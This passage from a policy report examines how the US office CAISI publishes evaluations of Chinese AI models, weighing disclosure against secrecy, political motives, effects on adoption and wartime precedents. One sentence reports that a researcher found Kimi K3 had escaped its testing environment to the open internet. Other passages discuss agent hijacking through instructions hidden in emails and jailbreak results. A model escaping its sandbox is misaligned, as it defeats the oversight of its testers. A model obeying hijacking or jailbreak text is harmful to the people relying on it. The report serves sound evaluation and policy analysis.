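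On balance, these answers support publishing the rate and keeping effective new attacks private, which is roughly what CAISI does. But the process is a poor fit for this kind of weakness. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of AI vulnerability and concludes that most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws, often because they arise from the way models learn. For example, a tendency to obey instructions found in emails has no single faulty line of code that a programmer could correct in an update, and a developer may reduce it by retraining without ever removing it.

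Disclosure under the process also normally includes telling the manufacturer. CAISI's announcement does not mention a private warning to DeepSeek, which may have had no suitable channel for receiving one. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

### What secrecy would have protected

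The strongest argument for publishing is that others could get the same information. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers, as any well-funded company could. Graphistry and Semgrep had published their tests before CAISI's assessment came out. More than two months before the intelligence agencies accused Z.ai of copying American models, Graphistry's researchers had suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios. UK AISI also ran its own tests of the model.

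Outsiders sometimes find problems that the government has not reported. Khanna cites a researcher who found in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. The joint British and American assessment of K3, published in July, describes no such escape.

This argument is weaker for the American models in the same reports. CAISI measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' outside filters switched off. Ordinary customers can't do that, so outsiders would have had more trouble reproducing the American scores than the Chinese ones. CAISI also published Mythos Preview's 57.2% on ExploitBench, which was arguably the strongest candidate in the GLM-5.2 report for secrecy as a capability relating to national security.

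Another argument for publishing the findings is that the people who most needed them had no security clearances. They included programmers choosing a model, companies that had already installed one and those companies' customers. The government had no list of these people, so it couldn't have briefed them privately. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made this point in a letter to two White House officials, writing that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Budd 2026).

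CAISI's place in the government also favored openness. It belongs to a civilian agency that writes voluntary standards, and it builds some of its tests with universities. Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and the field of AI evaluation. So CAISI would normally publish, but it can also keep secrets, since it works with the NSA and the Defense Department.

The main argument against publishing is that a public report gives the developer free advice. DeepSeek learned from CAISI that it had a hijacking problem and how it compared with its competitors. If a later model resists hijacking better, American companies that use it benefit, but so do Chinese government offices that an American agency might have wanted to spy on. The advice was limited, though, because DeepSeek did not receive the scenarios it would need to check a fix against CAISI's test.

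Published evaluations can also give attackers some guidance. AI Frontiers warns that criminals could use a powerful jailbreak before developers fix it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the jailbreak on the old copy even after a fix. CAISI reduced this risk by describing its DeepSeek jailbreak only as "common" in its announcement. Its GLM-5.2 report revealed more, because comparing the requests the model refused with those it accepted hints at how to phrase a request.

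The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for new attacks, dangerous biology and intelligence about Chinese users, and weakest for average scores. CAISI mostly follows that division in deciding what to publish.

### The reported pause in June 2026

The public record contains the White House's instruction to publish and the evaluations themselves, but there appears to be no official memo or statement showing that anyone considered classifying the evaluations and decided against it. CAISI's staff may never have considered the question.

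Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report from June 9, 2026, based on unnamed sources. According to the Journal, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The officials were worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

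Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on June 26, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Three weeks later, CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2, followed by reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Either the pause did not cover PRC models or it had ended by mid-July. CAISI's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment does not mention the pause.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the June order as one of several ways the administration sidelined the office. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, after four days. In August, Khanna was still asking Lutnick to justify the removal and the block on publishing, and noted that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. CAISI published its July reports during this turnover, and the decision to release them may have depended more on a few individuals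 than on settled policy.

### CAISI's work with defense and intelligence agencies

CAISI leads a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its members as experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The group had expanded by May 2026. These agencies have knowledge of weapons, codes and military networks that a standards agency lacks, and they would normally treat the most sensitive parts of it as classified.

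CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from the same month. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials wanted to understand the security implications of the models before they reached the market. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department then removed a section of its website about the agreements without explanation. These tests concern American models, and public sources do not show whether CAISI has also run a classified evaluation of a PRC model.

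President Trump signed the order behind the reported pause, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on June 2. It gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. The agencies would share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access.

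NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in this process. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that CISA can do its share, because the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. If CISA contributes little, the NSA will probably do more of the work and make more of the decisions about secrecy.

The early-access arrangement requires developers to cooperate, but the benchmarking is not limited to American models. The NSA could download GLM-5.3 and test it without asking Z.ai.

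Classified tests could restrict what CAISI publishes even if nobody orders another pause. Under the 2009 rules, anyone who summarizes classified information has to carry its classification over to the new document. If CAISI based part of a score on a classified benchmark, it might have to withhold that score or move it to a classified addendum. CAISI avoided this problem in its GLM-5.2 report by measuring hacking ability with ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are both public.

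## Political aims of publication and its effects

The law allowed officials to publish CAISI's findings but does not explain why they did. They may have wanted to warn users, discourage people from adopting Chinese models, promote American AI exports, reassure the public that the United States leads in AI, prepare restrictions or strengthen CAISI's own position. No public document ranks these aims, and different officials may have had different ones. The evidence for them comes from officials' statements, CAISI's choice of tests and the timing of its reports.

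### Lutnick's statements and CAISI's text

CAISI announced its first DeepSeek evaluation with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". Lutnick said DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese developer, so its results did not apply to foreign models from countries such as France or Canada.

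Lutnick repeated the message on X the next day, warning against letting "our adversaries" control AI (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025). That is a reasonable concern about DeepSeek's app, but DeepSeek does not control a copy of its model running on someone else's computer. The post was more accurate than the official statement in specifying that DeepSeek lagged most in hacking and software engineering.

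CAISI's own part of the announcement was less sweeping than Lutnick's statement but went further than the full report. The title stated that the evaluation "Finds Shortcomings and Risks". One heading generalized a cost finding that was based on a single pair of models. The opening listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but did not mention how fast downloads of its models had risen, which was one reason for the government's concern.

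The later announcements were plainer. CAISI gave neutral titles to its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The joint report on Kimi K3 has "preliminary" in its title and includes no statement from a politician. In it, UK AISI and CAISI warned that K3's overall hacking score was less certain than other models' scores because they had estimated it from a single benchmark. The change in tone began seven months before the joint report, so British involvement can't explain it.

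### Warning users or discouraging adoption

According to the 2025 announcement, security flaws and censorship might put application developers and consumers at risk. The hijacking results gave companies a good reason to limit what a DeepSeek agent could do. But the warning came eight months after R1's release and, as Tom's Hardware noted, did not cover the V3.2 model DeepSeek had just released. The V4 Pro evaluation contained no security results. If warning users had been the main aim, CAISI would probably have repeated the hijacking test on each major release.

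The announcement also contained no advice on using the models more safely. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) proposed that the cybersecurity agency CISA fill this gap with alerts on specific Chinese models. The alerts would explain how to detect and reduce the risks and would suggest secure alternatives.

Lutnick's statements are the clearest evidence that officials wanted to discourage adoption. Some supporters also saw the work as a way to discourage adoption. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, June 2026) praised CAISI for showing the relative ability of Chinese models "in a public fashion" and said its DeepSeek research helped businesses avoid unsafe platforms.

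CAISI's 2026 reports fit this aim less well. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was mostly cheaper than its American counterpart and that GLM-5.2 had resisted every publicly available hijacking attack CAISI tried. These findings would give buyers more reason to choose those models.

### Promoting exports

The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called its approach a "pro-export vision" in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that the contest was over which country provided "the digital lifeblood of the global economy". An official report that Chinese models are insecure could help American companies compete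 for foreign customers.

Officials may have hoped the reports would help exports, but the government made little use of them for this purpose. A serious export campaign would have shown them to foreign buyers. Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's technology office, wrote in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had released its first three assessments "with no diplomatic promotion or policy action". Allies in Asia and Europe were interested, but information sharing with them remained limited and sporadic.

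The reports tested such things as how easily DeepSeek's models can be jailbroken, so they also could not address some of those buyers' concerns about the United States, including the risk of losing access to American models. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, agreed that the US needed to have its technology "deployed around the world" but said it was too early to tell how American export-control decisions, such as a recent directive involving Anthropic, would affect that goal.

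### Reassuring the public

Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates" was reassuring, and some readers took the evaluation the same way. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), concluded that the United States appeared to be winning, "for now". Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the joint British and American results challenged Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese models.

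CAISI's September 2026 assessment of GLM-5.3 found that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the CCP used this finding to support a warning that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer held in critical areas of national security. An office trying mainly to reassure the public would have had reason to delay or soften the finding.

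Remler considers rankings a poor basis for policy. A growing American lead encourages complacency and a shrinking one encourages defeatism, but neither changes what a Chinese model can do to a hospital's computers. Remler would rather measure whether a model can carry out specific dangerous tasks. CAISI has moved partly in this direction by reporting how often models complete a simulated attack, though it still compares the results with those of American models.

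### Preparing restrictions

Some politicians wanted to use the first evaluation to support a ban. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that it might win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which he and a Democratic colleague had introduced in February 2025, before the evaluation was published.

Remler writes in Just Security that officials might want published tests before a ban because businesses and allied governments may see a ban without public evidence as arbitrary, and a ban based on evidence would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department already has a program for restricting foreign information technology. In 2024 it used the program to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. That ban did not depend on how well the software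 performed. In 2025 the department issued a rule covering a category of technology in Chinese and Russian connected vehicles. CAISI's results could help define a similar category of AI models, but a ban modeled on the Kaspersky case would not need them.

Remler wrote that, as of June 2026, the government had not acted against any Chinese AI developer since adding Z.ai to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. That listing came before CAISI published anything. If the first three evaluations were meant to prepare for restrictions, the government did not act on them quickly.

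### Establishing CAISI's own standing

CAISI had institutional reasons to publish, since public reports show Congress and the AI companies what a small office can do. It lost its old name and part of its mission in June 2025, and the administration repeatedly sidelined it in 2026. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought that Trump's June executive order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

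Reports on Chinese models are particularly useful for winning CAISI political support because both parties support the work. When the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, defended CAISI partly by citing its DeepSeek research. Two months later Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI was not publishing enough about Chinese propaganda. These responses show that the reports won CAISI support, but not that its staff published them for that reason. The reports have not protected CAISI's leaders, two of whom left within four months.

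### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The timing of the Kimi K3 report looks political because it came out in the same week as threats against the model's developer:

- **July 16, 2026:** Moonshot launched K3 and promised to release the weights by July 27.
- **July 21:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that the administration would investigate whether Chinese companies had distilled American models. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) reports that Bessent said it could impose sanctions if they had.
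- **July 23:** UK AISI and CAISI published their report.
- **By July 24:** Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation, and Bessent had written that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table".
- **July 27:** Moonshot released the weights, and China's Commerce Ministry condemned the accusations.

In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) called the posts by Kratsios and Bessent a "strong, coordinated signal". That description did not include the K3 report, and there is no public evidence that CAISI timed the report to support the posts. The release date of the weights is enough to explain the timing, since a warning about an open-weight model is most useful before anyone can download it. CAISI's director had also just resigned, which makes a carefully planned campaign involving the office less likely.

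The report's content was also poorly suited to the case for sanctions. It did not address distillation, and it found K3 well below the best American models at hacking. Froman and McGuire (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, contrast this finding with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to those models. Officials who wanted to present Moonshot as an immediate danger would have preferred a finding that K3 was better at hacking, although they could use the finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

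Even people in the administration's circle drew different lessons from K3. Sacks told Axios that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls", and used K3's success to argue against regulating American developers. Kratsios and Bessent cited K3 in arguing for punishing a Chinese developer. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) describes Trump as facing demands to respond while many companies preferred the cheaper Chinese models.

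### The charge of propaganda

Hartford made the most detailed case that the first evaluation was propaganda, calling it a policy document designed to discourage adoption and protect American commercial and strategic interests. Hartford wrote that a government may promote its own industry but should not present this as security research, and noted that CAISI tested models for Chinese bias but not American bias.

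This is a fair description of Lutnick's statement, which used a technical result to promote American products, but it is less fair to the report itself, since outside researchers have confirmed several of its main findings. For example, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency ran its own tests and also found official Chinese guidance embedded in models, and Sweden has no leading AI developer to protect from DeepSeek.

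CAISI's later record also counts against the charge of propaganda, since a propaganda office would have withheld results that favored Chinese models and emphasized censorship, the subject most embarrassing to Beijing. CAISI instead published results that favored Chinese models on price, hijacking and hacking ability, and its recent evaluations of PRC models leave out censorship.

CAISI's choice of which results to publish is harder to defend. It publishes detailed reports on Chinese models that use American models mainly for comparison. It also tests American models before release, but usually shares those results only with the developers. Even if every number in the public reports is accurate, readers could get a distorted picture because they learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones. The June 2026 pause made this imbalance worse if it stopped publication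 about American models but not Chinese ones, as CAISI's July reports suggest.

Remler counters in Just Security that government tests of Chinese models correct an imbalance, because American developers publish extensive safety documentation and Chinese developers do not. Until 2026, UK AISI's publications covered only American systems. The imbalance justifies testing Chinese models, but a developer's own safety documentation does not replace an independent report on its products.

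### Responses from China

Chinese officials have mostly responded to accusations and threats, not to CAISI's test results. On July 27, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the distillation claims lacked evidence and called the threatened sanctions "hegemonic behavior" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their success. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

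The ministry's argument about release dates is weak, because a developer can copy a model's answers as soon as it is available and add them late in training. Its claim that copying alone can't explain K3 has better support. Uren reports that Dean Ball, a senior strategist at OpenAI, and the researcher Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation accounted for the model's performance. Ball's view is notable because OpenAI has accused Chinese developers of copying.

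China responded similarly to the September advisory. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). The Commerce Ministry went further the same day, calling distillation a neutral and common technique and promising "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

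Chinese commentators have questioned the motives behind American research on these models. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reprinted an editors' note that accompanied the Chinese version of Remler's CNAS report. The editors wrote that the various "security threats" were ultimately a way to lobby the American state to suppress China, and asked readers to approach the report critically. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, predicted that more American pressure would backfire by turning a race to catch up with closed American models into a contest organized around a global open-source ecosystem. The center acknowledged that Chinese models still trailed the most advanced American systems.

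The Chinese developers have been more modest than their government. Moonshot said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", according to Uren, and DeepSeek had estimated a gap of three to six months for V4 Pro. These statements support CAISI's finding that the United States leads, but not its estimate of how large the lead is.

### Adoption before and after the evaluations

If CAISI's first evaluation was meant to stop people from using Chinese models, it failed. The figures in the table measure different things, so they do not show a trend, but none of the later ones suggests that overall use of Chinese models fell.

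| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Growth in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January 2025 (CAISI) | nearly 1,000% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads after a month, compared with R1's at the same age (CAISI) | 10% |
| July 27, 2026 | Weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, compared with US models (China Daily) | 14.1 times |
| November 2026 | Chinese share of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models (House committees) | 41% |

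The OpenRouter figure comes from China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain favor overseas* (2026). OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, and it measures use in tokens rather than users or money. It attracts people who compare prices, and its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The ratio therefore greatly overstates the Chinese share of all AI use, but it shows what price-conscious programmers choose when switching is easy.

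Individual companies mainly cite cost as their reason for choosing Chinese models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 default tools for its engineers and cut its AI costs by nearly half, partly through better caching and routing of requests. The startup Lindy moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026, after its AI bills exceeded its payroll. According to Huxiu's summary of the June CNAS report, American models on OpenRouter cost up to 17 times as much as comparable Chinese ones. By July 26, AP (2026) was describing AI as China's "hot new product" in the United States.

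The White House had told CAISI to publish on censorship, which seems to matter little to most customers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* makes this argument about the world market. A company that uses a model to fix software or sort invoices rarely asks it about Tiananmen Square.

CAISI's reports may still have affected adoption. Use might have grown even faster without them, and some banks or defense contractors may have rejected DeepSeek because of the hijacking results. China Daily counted 13 straight weeks in which Chinese models had led on OpenRouter, so the run began at about the start of May. CAISI published its fairly favorable V4 Pro evaluation on May 1, but DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier, and a capable new model at a low price is a much likelier cause of the increase than the evaluation. A better way to measure CAISI's influence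 would be to compare similar companies that did and did not know about its findings, or to ask buyers which evidence they had used.

There is little sign that cloud companies passed the findings on to their customers. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major provider to have said publicly that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", which leaves the testing to customers.

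### Bans and procurement rules

Governments began banning DeepSeek before CAISI published anything about it. Texas barred the app from state devices in January 2025, and Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices a few days later. Their main concern was data going to China, which CAISI did not test. The House select committee had also proposed a federal procurement ban in April 2025.

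In October 2026, the federal government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The order came over a year after the first evaluation but only a month after the intelligence agencies' advisory on distillation. CAISI's three most recent reports had covered Z.ai and Moonshot, not DeepSeek. The evaluations may have contributed to the decision, but the timing gives no reason to think they were its main cause.

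CAISI's influence is easiest to trace in Congress. The House committees cited NIST's first DeepSeek report in their letter to Airbnb. They also cited NIST's GLM-5.3 finding in the foreword to their November report, which recommends banning PRC models from federal contract work. That recommendation is not law. The committees had other evidence too, so they might have reached the same conclusion without CAISI's evaluations.

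Opponents of a broad ban can use the same evidence. Uren argues that American companies have good reasons to use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, run on the customer's own hardware and can help investigate cyberattacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because the safety guardrails of leading closed models blocked its analysis of the break-in by OpenAI's models. In Just Security, Remler opposes a rushed ban because it could not recall copies people have already downloaded. Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, said that excellent open-source models "should be used", though Nvidia benefits when more companies buy hardware to run them.

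### Whether developers fixed the flaws

DeepSeek-V3.2 resisted jailbreaks fairly well in later independent tests, but its resistance was probably not a response to CAISI's evaluation. An experimental version of V3.2 was already available when CAISI published, and the final version followed about two months later. DeepSeek had also described the jailbreak problem in its paper on R1. V3.2-Speciale, a sister model, was less resistant, which suggests that the company did not treat the problem as urgent in all its products.

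No comparable before-and-after evidence exists for hijacking. CAISI has not published hijacking results for V4 Pro, and it had not published any for Z.ai before GLM-5.2 did well. It could rerun the 2025 test on V4 Pro, since the weights are public. A lower hijacking rate would show that DeepSeek had improved, but not that CAISI's report was the reason, because DeepSeek could also have been responding to companies that build agents and want secure models.

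Z.ai's conduct looks somewhat more like a response to CAISI's findings. In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had refused none of its exploit-development tasks. Four weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with new safeguards and a delay before releasing the weights. But Z.ai attributed these precautions to the new model's unexpectedly strong hacking ability, and it may have started work on them before July.

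Publishing a high CCP alignment score can embarrass a Chinese company abroad. Even so, political slant is the flaw that developers are least likely to fix, because Chinese law requires it.

### Proposals for faster and more regular reports

Remler's main proposal was that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major release by seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. Each assessment would include at least the hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship tests from 2025. Classified or confidential parts would go to other agencies and, where appropriate, to allies within 96 hours. Remler estimated that this would cost $10–20 million a year.

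Under the proposal, the department would also announce in advance which developers and models it planned to test. This would partly answer the charge of propaganda, because officials could no longer choose models based on how bad the results were likely to look. Also, if the department had promised a censorship score and did not publish one, readers would know it was missing.

The 72-hour deadline is harder to defend. UK AISI and CAISI took seven days to publish on K3 and covered only hacking. Speed also makes mistakes more likely. An evaluator with a three-day limit might have published the Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3, which was far too low. Remler replies that even a preliminary evaluation is better than letting a model spread with no independent assessment. That is reasonable if evaluators state clearly how incomplete the early report is and follow it with a fuller one.

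Remler also recommended twice-yearly reports on China's AI industry to help Congress judge whether export controls are working. The national laboratories would secretly test Chinese models' abilities in military planning, hacking and biological weapons, and produce summaries that the government could declassify for use in CAISI's public reports. The State Department would work with allies to set up a system to coordinate when each country releases its findings.

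After the K3 report, Remler proposed in Just Security that the US conduct regular joint assessments with close partners, which Beijing would find harder to dismiss as American protectionism. The results could also inform voluntary NIST standards that cloud companies adopt first and federal contracts later require, as happened with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information. Remler estimated that a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models, would need $60 million a year.

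CAISI has not come close to meeting this schedule. It published its GLM-5.3 assessment about five weeks after Z.ai announced the model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and a month later CAISI had not published an evaluation of it.

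## Whether publication would continue in a war

CAISI has published its reports on PRC models only in peacetime, so it is unknown whether it would keep publishing them if the United States and China went to war. CAISI took between one and five weeks to report on the last two models it tested, so a short war over Taiwan could end before its next report was due. In a longer war, officials would have to decide whether to keep publishing, and the legal test for classifying a finding, expected damage to national security, would be easier to meet than in peacetime.

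Four earlier episodes give some guidance, but in none of them did the US government publish findings about a country it was then fighting.

| Episode | Released or withheld | Was the US at war with the country concerned? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon booklets on Soviet forces, 1981–1991 | released estimates of Soviet weapons | no |
| Cyber Command's malware postings, from 2018 | released samples of foreign hacking tools | no |
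| Intelligence on Russia and Ukraine, from late 2021 | released invasion plans and details of malware | no, but it was arming Ukraine |
| American research on nuclear fission, from 1940 | withheld physicists' own discoveries | not until December 1941 |

### The Pentagon's booklets on Soviet forces

In May 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave NATO's defense ministers classified briefings on the growth of Soviet forces. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's own account (DIA, 2019), several ministers asked him to find a way to release the information. The agency produced *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet whose first edition is dated September 1981. The booklet was useful to European governments, which faced public opposition to new American missiles in Western Europe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon's new book of Soviet military might* connected that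 opposition with Weinberger's figures on Soviet missiles aimed at the region.

The 1990 edition of *Soviet Military Power* was the ninth, and a retitled edition followed in 1991. The 1987 edition ran to nearly 400,000 copies, according to DIA. The agency credits the series with helping to raise American and allied defense spending, but it was judging its own work, and American spending had begun to rise before the first edition appeared.

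Critics disputed the booklets' accuracy from the start. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power*, the first edition said that one warhead from a ten-warhead Soviet SS-18 missile had a better than 50% chance of destroying an American missile silo. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a later CIA review of the classified estimates, found that American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles from 1977 to 1980 and did not realize this until 1983. The silo figure was therefore probably too high, although the officials who gave it may have believed it. The review also found that the estimates overstated the pace of Soviet strategic modernization every year from 1974 to 1986. The National Interest's *How the Pentagon Exaggerated Russia's Cold War Super Weapons* calls the booklets propaganda.

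Some apparent errors had an innocent explanation. Cordesman and Schemmer, in *The Failure to Defend Defense*, compared the 1981 booklet with charts Weinberger released in early 1983. The figure for average annual Soviet tank production was 1,920 in the charts, down from 2,700 in the booklet, and the figure for combat aircraft was 680, down from 1,260. Weinberger's office eventually explained that the new charts left out weapons built for export. By then, most reporters were too confused or skeptical to use any of the numbers.

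Cordesman and Schemmer, who supported higher defense spending, complained mainly that Weinberger had removed most comparisons of American and Soviet forces from the annual defense report and that the CIA had stopped publishing its estimate of Soviet military spending. The booklet still appeared, but it described only the Soviet side. Some CIA staff suspected that the agency had dropped the estimate because it would have shown Soviet spending growing more slowly. Cordesman and Schemmer could not confirm this, but CIA analysts had concluded in 1982 that Soviet spending was growing by about 2% a year, not the 4–5% they had previously estimated.

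The booklets are good evidence that the US government will publish information about a rival's strength when it needs public support at home and abroad, and it would need that support more in a war. They also suggest that publication could become less balanced, with officials reporting the frightening information about the rival and omitting the American side of the comparison. Readers in 1981 could not check the missile figures, whereas anyone with the hardware can rerun CAISI's public benchmarks. They could not do the same for a wartime report based on secret tests.

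### Malware samples from Cyber Command

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force, began uploading foreign malware to VirusTotal in November 2018. VirusTotal is a website where antivirus companies share suspicious files. Once a sample is there, the companies can update their products to block it, and its makers have to rewrite it. Cyber Command said the program was meant to improve security worldwide. It has posted tools that the US government or outside researchers attributed to Russia, North Korea and Iran, and in August 2020 it posted samples of Taidoor, which the government attributed to China. Cyber Command generally does not explain how it obtained a sample or which networks it was watching.

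The United States was not at war with any of these countries, although it was in a continuous contest with their hackers. The program shows that even a military command will disclose a secret if disclosure damages an opponent's weapon. That reasoning applies only partly to AI models, because no software can block GLM-5.3's general ability to write exploits the way an antivirus program can block a particular file. It applies even less to a hijacking flaw, which is a weakness in the Chinese product, so publishing it would help the Chinese military repair its own system.

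### Warnings before and during the war in Ukraine

In late 2021, the Biden administration began releasing intelligence about Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. It disclosed the number of troops Moscow planned to use and, in early February 2022, an alleged Russian plan to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. Officials wanted to prepare allies, discredit such pretexts in advance and, if possible, deter the invasion. They withheld the underlying evidence, and journalists openly complained about this. Russia invaded on February 24, but the warnings had made it harder for Moscow to blame Ukraine.

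US agencies continued to publish information about malware after Russia invaded Ukraine. Two days after the invasion, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory on WhisperGate and HermeticWiper, two programs that had destroyed data on Ukrainian computers. Private companies had already described both, so the agencies gave up little by issuing the advisory. In July 2022, Cyber Command published technical signs of malware that Ukraine's security service had found on Ukrainian networks. The intelligence that helped Ukraine find Russian targets mostly stayed secret.

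The agencies also chose when to publish. In May 2023, American and allied agencies published a long technical description of Snake, a Russian spying tool they had studied for almost 20 years. The FBI disabled Snake on infected American computers in the same operation. Secrecy had helped investigators watch the tool until they were ready to destroy it.

The United States was supplying weapons but was not fighting, so its conduct is weaker evidence than Ukraine's. Ukraine's computer emergency team published alerts on Russian malware throughout the invasion. In April 2022, it described an attempt to cut off electricity through an energy company's control systems. Ukraine therefore judged that warning its power companies was more important than hiding from Russia that it had found the malware.

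In June 2025, just over a week after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, four US agencies publicly warned American companies about Iranian hackers. A ceasefire was already in place and the warning was mostly general advice, so this example shows only that recent combat does not automatically stop public warnings.

### Fission research from 1940

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He failed when a group in Paris published anyway. In June 1940, two American physicists published their discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then organized a committee to which American journals sent their fission papers. Authors could have the submission date recorded to keep credit for their discoveries,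 but the papers stayed unpublished until after the war. The historian Spencer Weart tells this story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

The United States was at peace when scientists began voluntarily withholding their results, and the government took over later. Their silence may have hindered the German nuclear project. Enrico Fermi had found that pure graphite could work in a reactor, but he did not publish the result. A German measurement, probably made with impure graphite, suggested that graphite would not work. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project.

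Stopping publication can also reveal information. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from American journals, inferred that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If CAISI had reported on every major Chinese model and then skipped one, Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans had found something useful in it. CAISI currently publishes too irregularly for a gap to reveal much.

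The physicists were protecting discoveries that Germany had not made, whereas CAISI's reports mostly describe models that Chinese companies built and anyone can download. The precedent therefore strongly supports withholding information about new attack methods and the abilities of unreleased American models, but only weakly supports withholding a Chinese model's score on a public test.

### The cryptography request of late 2026

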